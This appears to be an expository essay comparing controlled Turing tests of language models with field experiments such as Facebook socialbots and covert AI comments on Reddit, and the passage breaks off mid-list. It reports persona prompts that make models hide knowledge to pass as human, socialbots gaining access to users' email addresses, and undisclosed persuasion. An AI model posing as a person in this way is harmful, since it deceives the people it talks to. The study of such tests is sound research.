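# Can machines pass as human? Controlled Turing tests compared with unscripted social experiments

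## What the tests ask and how they score it

The Turing test measures whether a machine can pass for a person in conversation. A judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden partner and then says whether that partner was a human or a machine. The judge knows from the start that the partner may be a machine, and the judge's only task is to find out. People reading an internet forum, by contrast, are there to argue or ask for advice. Nobody has told them that some of the accounts may be automated, and they may never wonder who wrote a comment. Reddit users were in this position in 2024 and 2025, when researchers posted machine-written comments in their discussions.

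Both controlled Turing tests and unscripted social experiments have produced claims that machines can deceive people. Comparing those claims requires some terms from experimental economics and the psychology of perception, and it helps to start with the game the controlled tests are based on.

### Turing's game and its two modern forms

Alan Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) describes a parlour game for a man, a woman and an interrogator, who sits in a separate room. The interrogator questions the other two, known only as X and Y, and must say which is the woman. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, while the woman tries to help. Turing wanted the replies typewritten, ideally over a teleprinter, so that the players' voices would not identify them. He then put a machine in the man's place and asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often as before. Later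 in the paper, a man takes the woman's part, which makes the game similar to the one researchers use today, in which a machine and a human both claim to be the human. Researchers still call the hidden players *witnesses*, as Turing did, and the questioner the *interrogator* or judge.

Turing's original measure compared two error rates. His better-known figure comes from a different passage, where he predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes. Some later writers turned this forecast into a rule that a machine passes if it fools 30% of its judges. Jones and Bergen (2024), in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, call that threshold arbitrary and doubt that Turing meant it to define success. They prefer 50%, the rate that guessing would produce.

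Current tests come in two forms. In a *three-party test*, the interrogator talks to one human and one machine and decides which is human. The score is the machine's *win rate*, the share of games in which the interrogator picks the machine, and 50% is chance. In a *two-party test*, the interrogator talks to a single witness and decides whether it is human. The score is the *pass rate*, the share of games in which the interrogator answers "human". Turing also mentioned a game without the third player, and compared it to oral exams that test whether a pupil understands something or has only memorized it.

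The two-party form is easier to run, and it avoids the problem of a dull or eccentric human witness making the machine look good by comparison. But it is probably easier for the machine to pass. Jones and Bergen (2025) give two reasons in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*. With two witnesses, the interrogator can compare the machine with an actual person, whereas with one she has to compare it with her own idea of how people talk. The interrogator with two witnesses also knows the *base rate*, the share of conversation partners who are machines, because exactly one of the two is a machine. A two-party interrogator may not know the base rate and can call every witness human.

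Rahimov, Zamler and Azaria (2025), in *The Turing Test is More Relevant Than Ever*, tried the same language models in both forms and report that a model could pass the simple test and fail the stricter one. Their comparison does not isolate the effect of the extra witness, because the stricter test also ran for five minutes instead of two, opened with a quiz to screen out inattentive participants, and offered a bonus for correct answers.

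### From contest to experiment

For four decades the game remained largely a subject for philosophers. Hugh Loebner, an American businessman, then offered $100,000 for a program that could pass an unrestricted test, with smaller annual prizes in the meantime. The first contest took place in Boston on 8 November 1991, and the Computer Museum's *Computers Fool Humans In Restricted Turing Test* (1992) records that Joseph Weintraub, the president of a small software company, won it. The test was restricted in that each conversation had to keep to a set subject, because no program of the time could handle a free-ranging discussion, as Discover (1992) explained. This helped the programs considerably. Weintraub could later think of questions that would have exposed his own program, but the rules excluded all of them. One judge also mistook a human participant for a computer, reasoning that no person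 could know so much about Shakespeare.

In *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test* (1993), the computer scientist Stuart Shieber concluded that the contest had no clear purpose and that its design ruled out any useful outcome. The contest dropped its restriction on conversation topics in 1995 and continued until 2019 or 2020 (accounts differ). According to Rahimov and colleagues, critics complained of superficial tricks and of untrained judges who decided in a hurry. The other well-known claim came in 2014, when organisers at the University of Reading announced that Eugene Goostman, a chatbot posing as a thirteen-year-old Ukrainian boy, had convinced 33% of its judges that it was human. That is above the 30% mark but well below 50%. The boy's age and nationality also gave judges a reason to excuse odd English and gaps in knowledge.

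Few of these events were controlled experiments, because a contest is meant to find a winner. The Loebner organisers ranked the entrants against one another and gave the annual prize to the best. The ranking identified the strongest program of the year, but it did not show whether judges could tell any of the programs from people, or whether another panel would have agreed. For their two-party study, by contrast, Jones and Bergen recruited 500 people through Prolific, a website that pays volunteers to take part in research. They randomly assigned them to be human witnesses or to question one kind of witness: a human, GPT-4, GPT-3.5 or ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s. They published their hypotheses in advance. They included ELIZA as a *manipulation check*, a comparison that shows the test could have detected a difference if one existed. Without such a check, a machine's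 score of 50% might only mean that the judges were not paying attention.

### Three questions under one word

When people say that a machine has "passed", they may have any of three questions in mind. The first, which the Turing test addresses, is whether a machine can pass for human while somebody is trying to find it out. The second is whether a machine in a forum or group chat goes undetected when nobody is examining it. The third is whether people who take a machine for a person buy, vote, confide or change their minds differently from people who know it is a machine.

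An answer to one of these questions does not answer the others, though researchers often reason as if it did. Jones and Bergen suggest that their result probably sets a lower bound on deception in ordinary life, because people outside the laboratory may not be alert to the possibility. That is plausible if only suspicion changes, but the available evidence and the machine's task change too. A forum user can read months of an account's earlier posts and see what other users think of it, which isn't possible in a five-minute chat with a stranger. On a forum, the machine also has to fit into a discussion and seldom has to answer direct personal questions.

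These tests are even further from measuring influence. A machine could pass as human without persuading anyone, and one clearly labeled as a machine might still be persuasive. Even a high win rate doesn't show whether passing as human makes a machine more persuasive. To test that, a researcher has to vary what people believe about their partner while keeping the messages the same.

### From the laboratory to the open field

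Economists have classified a similar range of designs in their own field. Harrison and List (2004), in *Field Experiments*, distinguished studies by six features and rejected the common view of field experiments as laboratory experiments with less control. *Types of experiments*, a set of university course notes, lists the features as the subject pool, the experience people bring with them, the goods, the rules of the task, the stakes and the surroundings. *Don't Give Up on Lab Experiments* (List, 2026) reduces these to three features with two options each: who takes part, in what environment, and whether they know that a study is under way. Changing these features one after another yields four designs. The last column of the table below applies them to machines that pose as people.

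| Design | Participants | Environment | Aware of the study? | Example with a hidden machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory experiment | Whoever is convenient, often students | Constructed | Yes | Undergraduates play a five-minute imitation game |
| Artefactual field experiment | People from the population of interest | Constructed | Yes | Forum moderators play the same game |
| Framed field experiment | People from the population of interest | Natural | Yes | Forum members use their own forum, knowing that researchers are watching |
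| Natural field experiment | People from the population of interest | Natural | No | Machine accounts post on the forum, and no member knows of the study |

In all four, the researcher randomly assigns what each person encounters. This distinguishes a natural field experiment from a *natural experiment*, in which the researcher only analyses variation that arose by itself. For example, a sociologist who studies the damage from a network of automated accounts after moderators discover it has not run a field experiment.

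List writes the difference between a laboratory estimate and the effect in the natural setting as a sum of gaps:

τ(lab) − τ° = Δ(population) + Δ(environment) + Δ(awareness) + Δ(participation)

Here τ° is the average effect among the people of interest, in their own surroundings, when none of them knows about a study. An artefactual experiment removes the population gap, and a framed one also removes the environment gap. A natural field experiment removes the remaining two gaps as well, because people who don't know about a study can't adjust their behaviour for an observer or choose whether to enrol. Knowing about a study can change behaviour a great deal. When List sent buyers to a sports-card show, the relation between the price dealers received and the quality they supplied varied sharply with whether the dealers knew of the research. The participation gap may also matter for imitation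 games, if the people who volunteer to spot chatbots are those who think they are good at it.

The classification's awareness criterion covers whether people know they are in a study. For imitation tests, it should also cover whether they know a machine may be present, because people can know one without the other. Participants in a *covert-partner experiment* agree to take part in research but learn only afterwards that one of their partners was a machine. If a company runs an experiment with a plainly labelled chatbot, its customers know about the machine but not the experiment. A Turing test judge knows both and a forum user knows neither, so a difference between their results could come from either kind of awareness or from the different setting.

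### Three kinds of validity

*Internal validity* is how safely one can attribute a result to the cause that the experimenters varied. Random assignment helps a great deal but is not enough. For example, researchers might let a machine reply to half the threads on a forum and leave the other half alone. If a suspicious user posts a warning that members in both halves read, the untouched threads are no longer a clean comparison, because the treatment has affected them too. List counts the absence of such spillover among the conditions that a laboratory can enforce, by seating people in separate cubicles. In a natural field experiment, researchers have to rely on the setting to meet that condition and show evidence that it does.

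*External validity* is how far a result holds for other people, places and times. A field experiment's realism does not guarantee it. In List's example, a retailer who runs a natural field experiment on customers in Atlanta in 2026 learns about those customers in that year, and a policymaker interested in Phoenix in 2030 needs a further argument to apply the result. The same caution applies to results from a forum with its own manners and moderators. It applies even more to results about a particular language model, since companies replace their models within months.

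A test has *construct validity* if it measures what it is said to measure. Setting the rules of a game doesn't guarantee this, because players may treat the game differently than the experimenter intended. *Human or Not?*, an online game from 2023, paired more than 1.5 million people with either a human or a chatbot for two minutes. Rahimov and colleagues object that its players received no clear instructions, and that some amused themselves by answering as a chatbot would. When a judge called such a player a machine, the game recorded an error even though the judge had read the conversation fairly well, so the score in that case measured the player's acting.

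### Separating skill from suspicion

A judge's share of correct verdicts depends on both how well she can tell machines from humans and how ready she is to say "machine". Psychologists separate the two with *signal detection theory*. The theory assumes that every conversation leaves her with some impression of how machine-like her partner was. Machines tend to seem more machine-like than humans do, but the two ranges overlap. In this model, the judge sets a cut-off and says "machine" whenever the impression exceeds it, and "human" otherwise.

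A *hit* is a machine that she calls a machine, and a *false alarm* is a human that she calls a machine. *Sensitivity*, written d′, is the distance between the average impressions that machines and humans leave, in units of their spread:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. A judge who says "machine" equally often for humans and machines has a d′ of zero. Her cut-off, or *criterion*, is the amount of evidence she needs before she says "machine". A common measure is c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)], which is negative for a judge who says "machine" readily and positive for one who says it reluctantly.

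Take two judges who each play 100 two-party games, 50 with humans and 50 with the same machine.

| | Suspicious judge | Trusting judge |
|---|---|---|
| Hits | 40 of 50 (80%) | 30 of 50 (60%) |
| False alarms | 20 of 50 (40%) | 10 of 50 (20%) |
| Correct verdicts | 70 of 100 | 70 of 100 |
| d′ | 0.84 − (−0.25) ≈ 1.1 | 0.25 − (−0.84) ≈ 1.1 |
| Criterion c | −0.29 | +0.29 |
| Machine's pass rate | 20% | 40% |

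The judges are equally accurate and equally sensitive, and the machine has not changed. It still does twice as well with the trusting judge. Anyone who uses the 30% mark would announce that the machine failed with one judge and passed with the other. (Equal accuracy goes with equal d′ here because the two sets of rates mirror each other. A judge with 90% hits and 50% false alarms also gets 70 verdicts right, but her d′ is about 1.3.)

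Accuracy also depends on the base rate. If only 10 of the 100 partners were machines and both judges kept the same hit and false-alarm rates, the suspicious judge would get 62 verdicts right and the trusting one 78, with d′ unchanged. Real judges may change how they judge when machines become rare, which is a separate effect of base rates on detection.

In Jones and Bergen's two-party experiment, interrogators judged GPT-4 to be human in 54% of games. This is statistically no different from chance, and on that basis Jones and Bergen say that people could not distinguish it from a human. But the interrogators judged actual humans to be human in 67% of games, significantly more often. They therefore correctly identified GPT-4 as a machine in 46% of games (hits) and mistook humans for machines in 33% (false alarms), which gives a d′ of about 0.34. For ELIZA, which passed in 22% of games, d′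 is about 1.2. So these interrogators, as a group, had a little ability to separate GPT-4 from people. Comparing the pass rate with 50% hides this because they leaned towards answering "human". Turing's own comparison, between the errors in one game and the errors in another, would have shown it. In the simple test that Rahimov and colleagues ran, d′ can't be calculated, because every partner was a machine and there is no false-alarm rate. A low hit rate in that test could mean convincing machines or merely trusting judges.

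A three-party test largely avoids this difficulty. An interrogator who suspects everybody still has to name one witness as the human, so her suspicion doesn't bias the result, and a 50% win rate for the machine means that she cannot tell the two apart. A win rate far above 50%, such as the 73% that Jones and Bergen found for GPT-4.5, means that interrogators noticed a difference between the witnesses but drew the wrong conclusion from it.

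Open forums provide much less data for scoring, because users rarely say whether they think a comment was written by a human or a machine. A researcher can count how often users accuse machine accounts and human accounts of being machines. But when nobody makes an accusation, readers may have decided the commenter was human, or they may never have considered the question.

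## The case for controlled imitation games

In every imitation game, the judge gives a verdict that is either right or wrong, whereas forum users seldom give one. Researchers who favour controlled games start from this advantage. They accept an artificial situation in order to get a result that other people can check and that can be traced to a definite cause.

A well-designed three-party test serves both aims. A computer randomly assigns a machine to each interrogator, so one machine can't do better by drawing more gullible judges. A real person takes part in every game, which gives the machine a human standard to match and fixes the base rate at 50%. The researchers *preregister* their hypotheses, filing them with a registry before collecting data, so they can't choose a convenient definition of "passing" after seeing the scores. If they also publish the transcripts, readers can check whether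 the judges asked serious questions.

In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, the journal version of their 2025 preprint, Jones and Bergen (2026) argue that a high score on most AI benchmarks may reflect memorised answers, because the benchmarks are fixed sets of narrow questions. An interrogator can follow a weak answer with a harder question that nobody wrote in advance. They also argue that the three-party form supports a stronger conclusion, because winning half its three-party games shows that judges can't tell a machine from a person, while a high two-party pass rate shows only that the machine is easy to mistake for one.

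### Earlier tests of language models

The first large test of language models was the online game Human or Not. Di Maio, Guidi and colleagues (2026), in *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!*, report that it recorded more than 10 million conversations in its first month. Players correctly guessed whether their partner was a human or a bot 68% of the time overall, and 60% of the time when the partner was a bot. The developers had given the bots backstories, slang and deliberate mistakes, and some bots left mid-game.

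Jones and Bergen's first attempt was *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023), a two-party test. Some versions of GPT-4 cleared the 30% mark, but their scores varied widely with the prompt, and ELIZA did better than GPT-3.5 and several versions of GPT-4. The two-party experiment of 2024 was better controlled, and its main result was a 54% pass rate for GPT-4. Jones and Bergen then repeated it with undergraduates and a newer model, GPT-4o, which passed in 77% of games, while real people passed in 71%. Since the model now scored about as high as people in the easier two-party form, the harder form was the obvious next step.

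### The three-party experiment

Jones and Bergen recruited 126 psychology undergraduates at the University of California San Diego (UCSD), who received course credit, and then 158 people through Prolific. The students averaged about 21 years old and the Prolific group about 39. Each participant played eight rounds, four as interrogator and four as human witness, in random order.

In each round, the interrogator saw a split screen with two chats, one with another participant and one with a machine. She sent the first message in both. Each player could send one message at a time, of up to 300 characters, and the software delayed the machine's replies according to the length of the messages. The interrogator had five minutes but could decide earlier. She chose which chat partner she believed was human, rated her confidence and gave her reasons, but did not learn whether she was right.

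The machines were GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o from OpenAI, LLaMa-3.1-405B from Meta, and ELIZA. The language models used one of two prompts. The shorter one told the model that it was about to take part in a Turing test and had to convince the interrogator that it was human. It also included the instructions given to human players, recent news, and facts that all participants would know, such as their pay or the current psychology courses. The *persona prompt* also had the model play a young, introverted person who knows internet culture and uses slang.

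In four rounds, each interrogator met GPT-4.5 with the persona, LLaMa with the persona, one of those two models without it, and either ELIZA or GPT-4o without it. After exclusions, Jones and Bergen analysed 1,023 games, with a median length of eight messages over 4.2 minutes. The table gives the machines' win rates.

| Machine witness | Students | Prolific | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
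| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

The persona doubled GPT-4.5's win rate. Because the software assigned the versions at random and everything else stayed the same, the prompt is the only plausible cause. A researcher who found two successful machine accounts on a forum, one chatty and one formal, could not draw such a conclusion, because the accounts would also differ in their topics, readers and history. The experiment does not show which part of the persona raised the win rate. It might have been the slang, the shyness or the narrower range of knowledge.

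The comparison between students and Prolific workers lacks this protection. The students were better judges of every machine, but they differed from the Prolific group in age and in how they were rewarded, and the machines they judged had slightly different prompts. Jones and Bergen suggest that students could draw on what they had in common, such as campus lunch spots and the latest slang. The students also asked more questions about logic and mathematics, but they outperformed the Prolific group with all but one kind of question, so their choice of questions probably explains little of their advantage.

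Jones and Bergen think a machine that needs a persona prompt can still pass, because every AI system, including ELIZA, needs some programming or instruction. Without any prompt, a language model would fail simply because it would admit to being one. They also expect that developers could train a model to behave the same way without the prompt. This is a reasonable defence of the claim that the model and its instructions passed together, though it leaves open who is responsible for the persona. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says that the models can appear human but may be less able to work out what appearing human would take.

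### Proving a pass from a null result

A win rate of 50% means little if the interrogators were not paying attention, so Jones and Bergen again used ELIZA as a manipulation check. The interrogators picked the human over ELIZA in 77% of games, significantly more often than chance in both groups. Five minutes of typed chat was enough for them to detect at least a crude machine.

Comparison with ELIZA does not solve a second, purely statistical problem. Jones and Bergen counted a machine as passing if its win rate was not significantly below 50%. But a nonsignificant result can mean either that there is no real difference or that the study was too small to detect one, so this criterion is easier to meet in a small study. GPT-4.5 without the persona won 32 of its 76 games (42%) against Prolific interrogators, which was not significantly below 50%, so it passed with that group. With the same win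 rate over about 110 games, it would have failed.

LLaMa's result with the students has the same weakness. With the persona, it won 49 of 108 games, or 45%. Allowing for sampling error, its true win rate could be anywhere between about 36% and 55%. The data therefore fit a perfect imitation, but they also fit judges who are right 64% of the time. (The article prints a P value of 0.08 for this comparison, while its own counts give about 0.17. Neither is significant, and readers can find the slip only because Jones and Bergen published the counts.)

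A stricter method would be to set a range in advance, such as 45% to 55%, and to declare a pass only if the whole plausible range of the machine's score falls inside it. Even a machine that scored exactly 50% would need about 385 games to meet that standard, and no machine in the experiment played more than 254.

Jones and Bergen's most secure finding is for GPT-4.5 with the persona, which avoids the problem because it won significantly more than half its games in both groups. Researchers can establish such a result with a standard significance test, by rejecting the hypothesis that the judges were guessing. Jones and Bergen had preregistered this as a stronger test, although they know of nobody who has proposed it as a requirement for passing.

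### Fifteen minutes instead of five

In the original games, interrogators had only five minutes to split between two conversations. Those who spent longer on games with LLaMa tended to be more accurate, which suggested that extra time might expose it. Jones and Bergen therefore preregistered a third study, in which each game lasted 15 minutes and nobody could stop early. They recruited 205 people through Prolific, who played 396 games with a median of 22 messages per conversation. OpenAI had since withdrawn GPT-4.5, so they used GPT-5 in its place, with the same persona.

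GPT-5 won 59% of its games, LLaMa 56% and ELIZA 17%. GPT-5's rate was only just significantly above chance (50%) after correction for multiple tests, and LLaMa's did not differ significantly from chance.

LLaMa provides the best evidence on the effect of the extra time, since the model, the persona and the method of recruitment stayed the same. Its win rate among Prolific interrogators fell from 65% to 56%, a drop that chance could explain (P is about 0.11 on the published counts). ELIZA's also fell, from 27% to 17%. The gap between GPT-4.5's 76% and GPT-5's 59% is larger, but the model and the time limit changed together, so their effects can't be separated. Longer games may well help judges a little, but not enough to push either language model below 50%.

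### What the judges asked and relied on

The transcripts and written reasons show how the interrogators approached the five-minute games. Interrogators made small talk about the witness's day, job or other personal details in 61% of games, and asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences in half of all games. They asked directly whether the witness was human in 19%. Only 12% of games included questions on knowledge or reasoning, the kind Turing had imagined.

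Interrogators were most accurate when they used less popular approaches, either typing something strange, such as nonsense words, or trying a *jailbreak*, a message meant to make a language model abandon its instructions. Questions about the weather or human experiences were among the least useful. Jones and Bergen point out that a model's training data contain a lot of writing about falling in love or feeling the wind on one's face, so such answers are probably easy to imitate. Nobody assigned strategies at random, so these findings are only correlations, and the interrogators who thought of a jailbreak may have been better judges anyway.

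To explain their verdicts, interrogators most often cited the witness's writing style (27%) and the flow of the conversation (23%). Many reported only a gut feeling. Verdicts tended to be more accurate when interrogators noticed how a witness handled questions, such as always asking one back, or that a witness lacked knowledge an AI should have. This last clue helps explain why the persona mattered, because a language model has to leave much of its knowledge out of its answers to resemble an ordinary person.

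Jones and Bergen also checked whether some kinds of people were better judges. Age, knowledge of language models and frequent chatbot use did not predict accuracy consistently across the two groups, and no such characteristic predicted it in the 15-minute study.

### Three-party tests with other results

Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2025), in *A Rigorous Turing Test*, report almost the opposite outcome. They argue that nobody had followed Turing's instructions faithfully, and object in particular to time limits. They read Turing's five minutes as part of his forecast, not as a rule of the game. A limit may push judges towards simpler questions. It also lets a chatbot "steal time" by writing long answers, which leave the interrogator time for fewer questions.

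An experiment at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand included Turing's original man-and-woman game as the benchmark for the machine's score. It had no time limit, and both kinds of game took longer than five minutes. After excluding ten games because of server trouble or misunderstood roles, the researchers had 37 of each kind. Each of the 185 participants played one role in one game. Turing had said in 1952 that the judge should not be an expert on machines, so the researchers kept students and staff of computer science and philosophy out of the machine game. The machine was GPT-4-Turbo, and only one of the 37 interrogators mistook it for the human.

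A smaller test had a similar result. Interrogators identified ChatGPT-4 in nine of ten seven-minute games, and Restrepo Echavarria (2025), in *ChatGPT-4 in the Turing Test*, concluded that it had yet to pass. According to Temtsin and colleagues, he put its probability of passing at 0.98%. That figure is the probability that ten judges who were all guessing would get exactly nine right. It is good evidence that these judges were not guessing, but it doesn't measure how likely ChatGPT-4 is to pass a test. Giunti (2025), in *ChatGPT-4 in the Turing Test*, disputes the conclusion that ChatGPT-4 fails. Temtsin and colleagues add that Restrepo Echavarria did not specify whether the two conversations ran side by side or one after the other, and gave no reason for choosing seven minutes.

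In May 2026, researchers in Finland ran another test without a time limit, and this time the machine did well. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, had predicted that it would fail because Finnish makes up a small share of the text used to train language models, and everyday spoken Finnish differs considerably from the written standard. Their participants played judge and witness at the same time. Each judge sent a question to another participant and to ChatGPT 5.2, saw both answers together, and then said which was human and how sure she was. She had to do this at least three times before her final verdict. Games lasted between 30 and 100 minutes.

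Segersven and Henttonen also changed the source of the persona by describing the experiment to the model and asking it to write the prompt. The model wrote instructions to play a Finnish student or working adult aged 18 to 35 who writes casually, forgets details and avoids lists. The researchers added only that each answer should be about as long as the human's.

Of the 36 judges who finished, 17 chose correctly, 16 chose wrongly and three were too unsure to count either way. The verdicts after each question were also split almost evenly, with 66 right, 70 wrong and 42 undecided. Colloquial Finnish was especially misleading. Judges cited it as a sign of a human in 23 of these verdicts, and only two were correct.

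This is a null result from a small sample, so the statistical problem described above is worse here. Segersven and Henttonen score judges by subtracting wrong verdicts from right ones and dividing by the total, so a score of zero means chance. The average final score was 0.03, but the plausible range runs from about −0.30 to 0.36. At the upper end, judges would be right roughly two times in three. The test also didn't include a weak machine like ELIZA, which would have shown whether the judges could detect one. The researchers can only point out that some methods of judging worked better than others, which would be unlikely if everyone had been guessing.

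| Test | Machine | Time | Games | Judge chose the machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jones and Bergen | GPT-4.5 with persona | 5 minutes | 254 | 73% |
| Jones and Bergen | GPT-5 with persona | 15 minutes | 150 | 59% |
| Segersven and Henttonen | ChatGPT 5.2 with persona | No limit | 36 | 44% (8% undecided) |
| Restrepo Echavarria | ChatGPT-4 | 7 minutes | 10 | 10% |
| Temtsin and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | No limit | 37 | 3% |

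ChatGPT 5.2 seems to be the newest model in any published three-party test, and no three-party results appear to exist for models released in 2026.

### What could explain the gap

Chance cannot explain the gap between 73% and 3%, even with only 37 games. But the tests differ in several ways, and no single experiment has varied each of these separately. Jones and Bergen's other results give some idea of how much each difference might matter.

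The model and its prompt probably account for most of the gap. Without a persona, GPT-4o, a later relative of GPT-4-Turbo, won 17% of its games against the San Diego students, which is much closer to the Canterbury figure than to GPT-4.5's. The remaining difference is between one game out of 37 and nine out of 54, so part of it may be luck. But a model of that generation can do far better with a persona. GPT-4o scored 77% with one in the two-party test. Temtsin and colleagues are suspicious of such personas. The prompt in the two-party test told the model that it was young and sassy, knew little and was bad at maths, which they compare with Eugene Goostman's disguise as a thirteen-year-old.

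Restrepo Echavarria's interrogators recognised ChatGPT-4 because its intellectual abilities seemed greater than those of an individual human. A persona that hides knowledge would remove this sign. His result is therefore compatible with Jones and Bergen's, since a model may fail when it shows its abilities and pass when instructed to hide them.

Temtsin and colleagues treat time as more important. They note that the models passed by a narrower margin in 15 minutes than GPT-4.5 had in five, and they ask whether removing the limit would change the outcome. In the Finnish games, judges did no better than chance even though some games lasted more than an hour, which is evidence against a large effect. But Segersven and Henttonen used a newer model and matched the length of its answers to the human's, which may have removed a useful clue. Extra time could still matter with older models, or for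 judges who know how to use it.

Differences between participants are a weaker explanation. The Canterbury players in the machine game averaged 22 years old, much like the San Diego students. Even between students and Prolific workers, any one machine's win rate differed by no more than about 21 percentage points. Practice cannot explain the gap either, since the Canterbury interrogators judged only once and the San Diego interrogators judged four times.

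A direct test would be simple to design. Researchers could run one current model with and without a persona, and with and without a time limit, against judges from a single pool. They would need several hundred games for each combination to treat a score near 50% as evidence of a pass.

### Humans and machines in one room

Di Maio and colleagues designed TuringHotel to be more like ordinary group chats, which have no interrogator. Their system placed people and language models in anonymous rooms of four, where they talked for three minutes on no set subject. Nobody knew how many of the four were human. At the end, every member, including the machines, had to say which of the others were people. Seventeen people and 19 artificial agents took part.

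The people were 72% accurate and the machines 47%, but it is unclear what these percentages measure. In the text, an answer is correct only if it identifies all the humans in the room and nobody else, which a guesser would manage one time in eight. The chart's caption defines accuracy as correctly labelling each participant as human or AI, which would make 72% much less impressive. The sample also leaned heavily towards computing, the field of 13 of the 17 people.

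The machines' messages differed from people's in some obvious ways. The machines sent about three and a half times as many messages, and theirs were more than three times as long as the human ones, which averaged 5.3 words. People made roughly twice as many spelling mistakes. The machines ran on small, freely available models, the largest with about 20 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network), whereas LLaMa-3.1-405B has 405 billion. TuringHotel's results therefore don't show whether a group would expose a model like GPT-4.5.

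Its design shows how a more natural setting makes results harder to interpret. Judges did not know what share of the participants were machines, and most of their evidence came from talkative machines. A mistaken vote could mean that a machine was convincing, that a human was silent, or that the judge was wrong about how many participants were human.

### Limits that the design imposes

Imitation games are controlled partly because they restrict the interaction. In Jones and Bergen's games, the witnesses were mostly strangers to the interrogator and could communicate only through short typed messages. The machine did not have to give useful advice or remember what it had told someone the week before. Jones and Bergen expect that tests lasting an hour or several hours would be more demanding and better indicate whether a machine could keep up a long-running fraud.

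The judges received course credit or a payment for taking part, so they didn't have much reason to try hard. Jones and Bergen suggest that future studies recruit experts in AI or psychology, let judges practise with feedback, and offer incentives to see whether people become more discerning. Untrained judges are the right people to study for some purposes, but their scores so far cannot show the best that a human judge could do.

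Jones and Bergen chose the persona prompt after an exploratory study of five prompts and seven language models, in which it performed best with GPT-4.5 and LLaMa. They then tested those combinations in new games, so a lucky score in the pilot could not inflate the published win rates. But those rates describe some of the best combinations the researchers could find, and an ordinary chatbot with an ordinary prompt would probably do worse. The human witnesses received no comparable coaching, and Jones and Bergen acknowledge that people might have matched GPT-4.5 if they too had played an introverted 19-year-old who uses slang.

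The interrogators also knew that one of their two witnesses was a machine, while people elsewhere online usually have no such warning. In the university's account of the study, Jones nevertheless advises people to be much less confident that strangers they meet online are human. The experiment gives some support to that advice, because interrogators often chose the wrong witness even when they were looking for a machine.

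## The case for unscripted field settings

Researchers who prefer field settings think that a judge who is looking for a machine doesn't represent other people well. People who go online to argue or keep up with friends think about who a stranger is only as much as they need to for those purposes. These researchers also care less about whether someone judges a stranger to be human or machine than about what that person does next. Someone who mistakes a program for a person may accept its friend request, let it see private details or change an opinion, and any harm or benefit comes from those actions.

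Two research teams have tested machines in unscripted field settings. The computer scientists Boshmaf, Muslukhov and colleagues argue in *The Socialbot Network* (2011) that realistic experiments with minimal risk are the only reliable way to estimate whether an attack by automated accounts would work. University of Zurich researchers, who ran machine accounts on Reddit, made a similar argument in *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), an extended abstract they circulated anonymously. Earlier studies had found language models persuasive, but mostly in artificial settings and often with paid participants who knew they were being observed. The Zurich team doubted that these findings would carry over to ordinary discussions, where many other things affect whether people change their minds.

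### Automated friends on Facebook

Boshmaf and colleagues ran 102 *socialbots* on Facebook for eight weeks. A socialbot is a program that controls a social media account and poses as the account's human owner. The researchers expected Facebook to be a hard target because people used it mainly to keep in touch with friends and family, and because the company's automated system checked every action on the site for abuse.

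The socialbots could hardly communicate. They only posted random quotations copied from a website and sent friend requests. They began by befriending one another, since people are more willing to connect with a profile that already has friends. Then they sent requests to 5,053 randomly chosen users, and 976 (19.3%) accepted. The acceptance rate was higher for profiles presented as women (22.3%) than for those presented as men (15.9%).

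Over the next six weeks, the socialbots sent requests to 3,517 friends of the people who had already accepted. This time 54.6% accepted, and the rate rose with the number of mutual friends, to as much as 80%. Across both phases, 3,055 of 8,570 requests succeeded. (The separate counts for the two phases add up to 158 fewer, perhaps because some users accepted after the researchers had finished counting the first phase.) These acceptances raised the share of these users whose email addresses the socialbots could see from 2.4% to 71.8%.

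An interrogator in a Turing test would have exposed any of these programs with the first question. Nobody on Facebook needed to question them, so passing as human was far easier there than in an imitation game. This supports the case for field settings, because a laboratory test would have led researchers to expect the programs to fail on Facebook.

The acceptance rates are harder to interpret as evidence about passing for human. A user who accepts every request may never form an opinion about who sent it. Boshmaf and colleagues also did not have human strangers send requests for comparison, so nobody can tell whether 19.3% is lower than a real person would have achieved. The jump to 54.6% may not be entirely due to mutual friends. The users in the second phase were friends of people who had just accepted a stranger, and they may have been readier to accept strangers themselves.

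The researchers checked whether the people accepting were real. They argued that a random sample from millions of profiles was unlikely to contain many socialbots. The timing was also consistent with real users, since about half of the acceptances came within a day and Facebook reported that half of its active users logged in on any given day.

Facebook blocked 20 of the 102 socialbot accounts, and only after users had flagged them as spam, so some users noticed that something was wrong. The researchers learned about the flags from the notice Facebook displayed when they tried to log in, and would have missed them if they had only read the replies. In a pilot study, where the socialbots neither befriended one another nor posted updates, Facebook had blocked 93% of 15 accounts.

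### The experiment on r/ChangeMyView

The Zurich researchers wanted to know whether language models could change people's minds, whereas the programs on Facebook didn't have to say anything convincing. They chose r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit community of almost four million users where members record when they change their minds. The *original poster* states an opinion and invites others to argue against it, and every direct reply must challenge some part of it. If a comment leads the poster to reconsider, she awards its author a *delta* (∆).

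From November 2024 to March 2025, the researchers' accounts replied to posts on the forum without revealing that language models wrote the replies. In a statement in Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), the researchers explained that disclosure "would have rendered the study unfeasible".

Their software handled each post in several steps. It first discarded posts that required knowledge of events after December 2023, the earliest date at which any of the models' knowledge ended. It then randomly assigned each remaining post to one of three conditions, keeping the groups similar in topic and reading difficulty:

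- In the *generic* condition, the language models saw only the title and text of the post.
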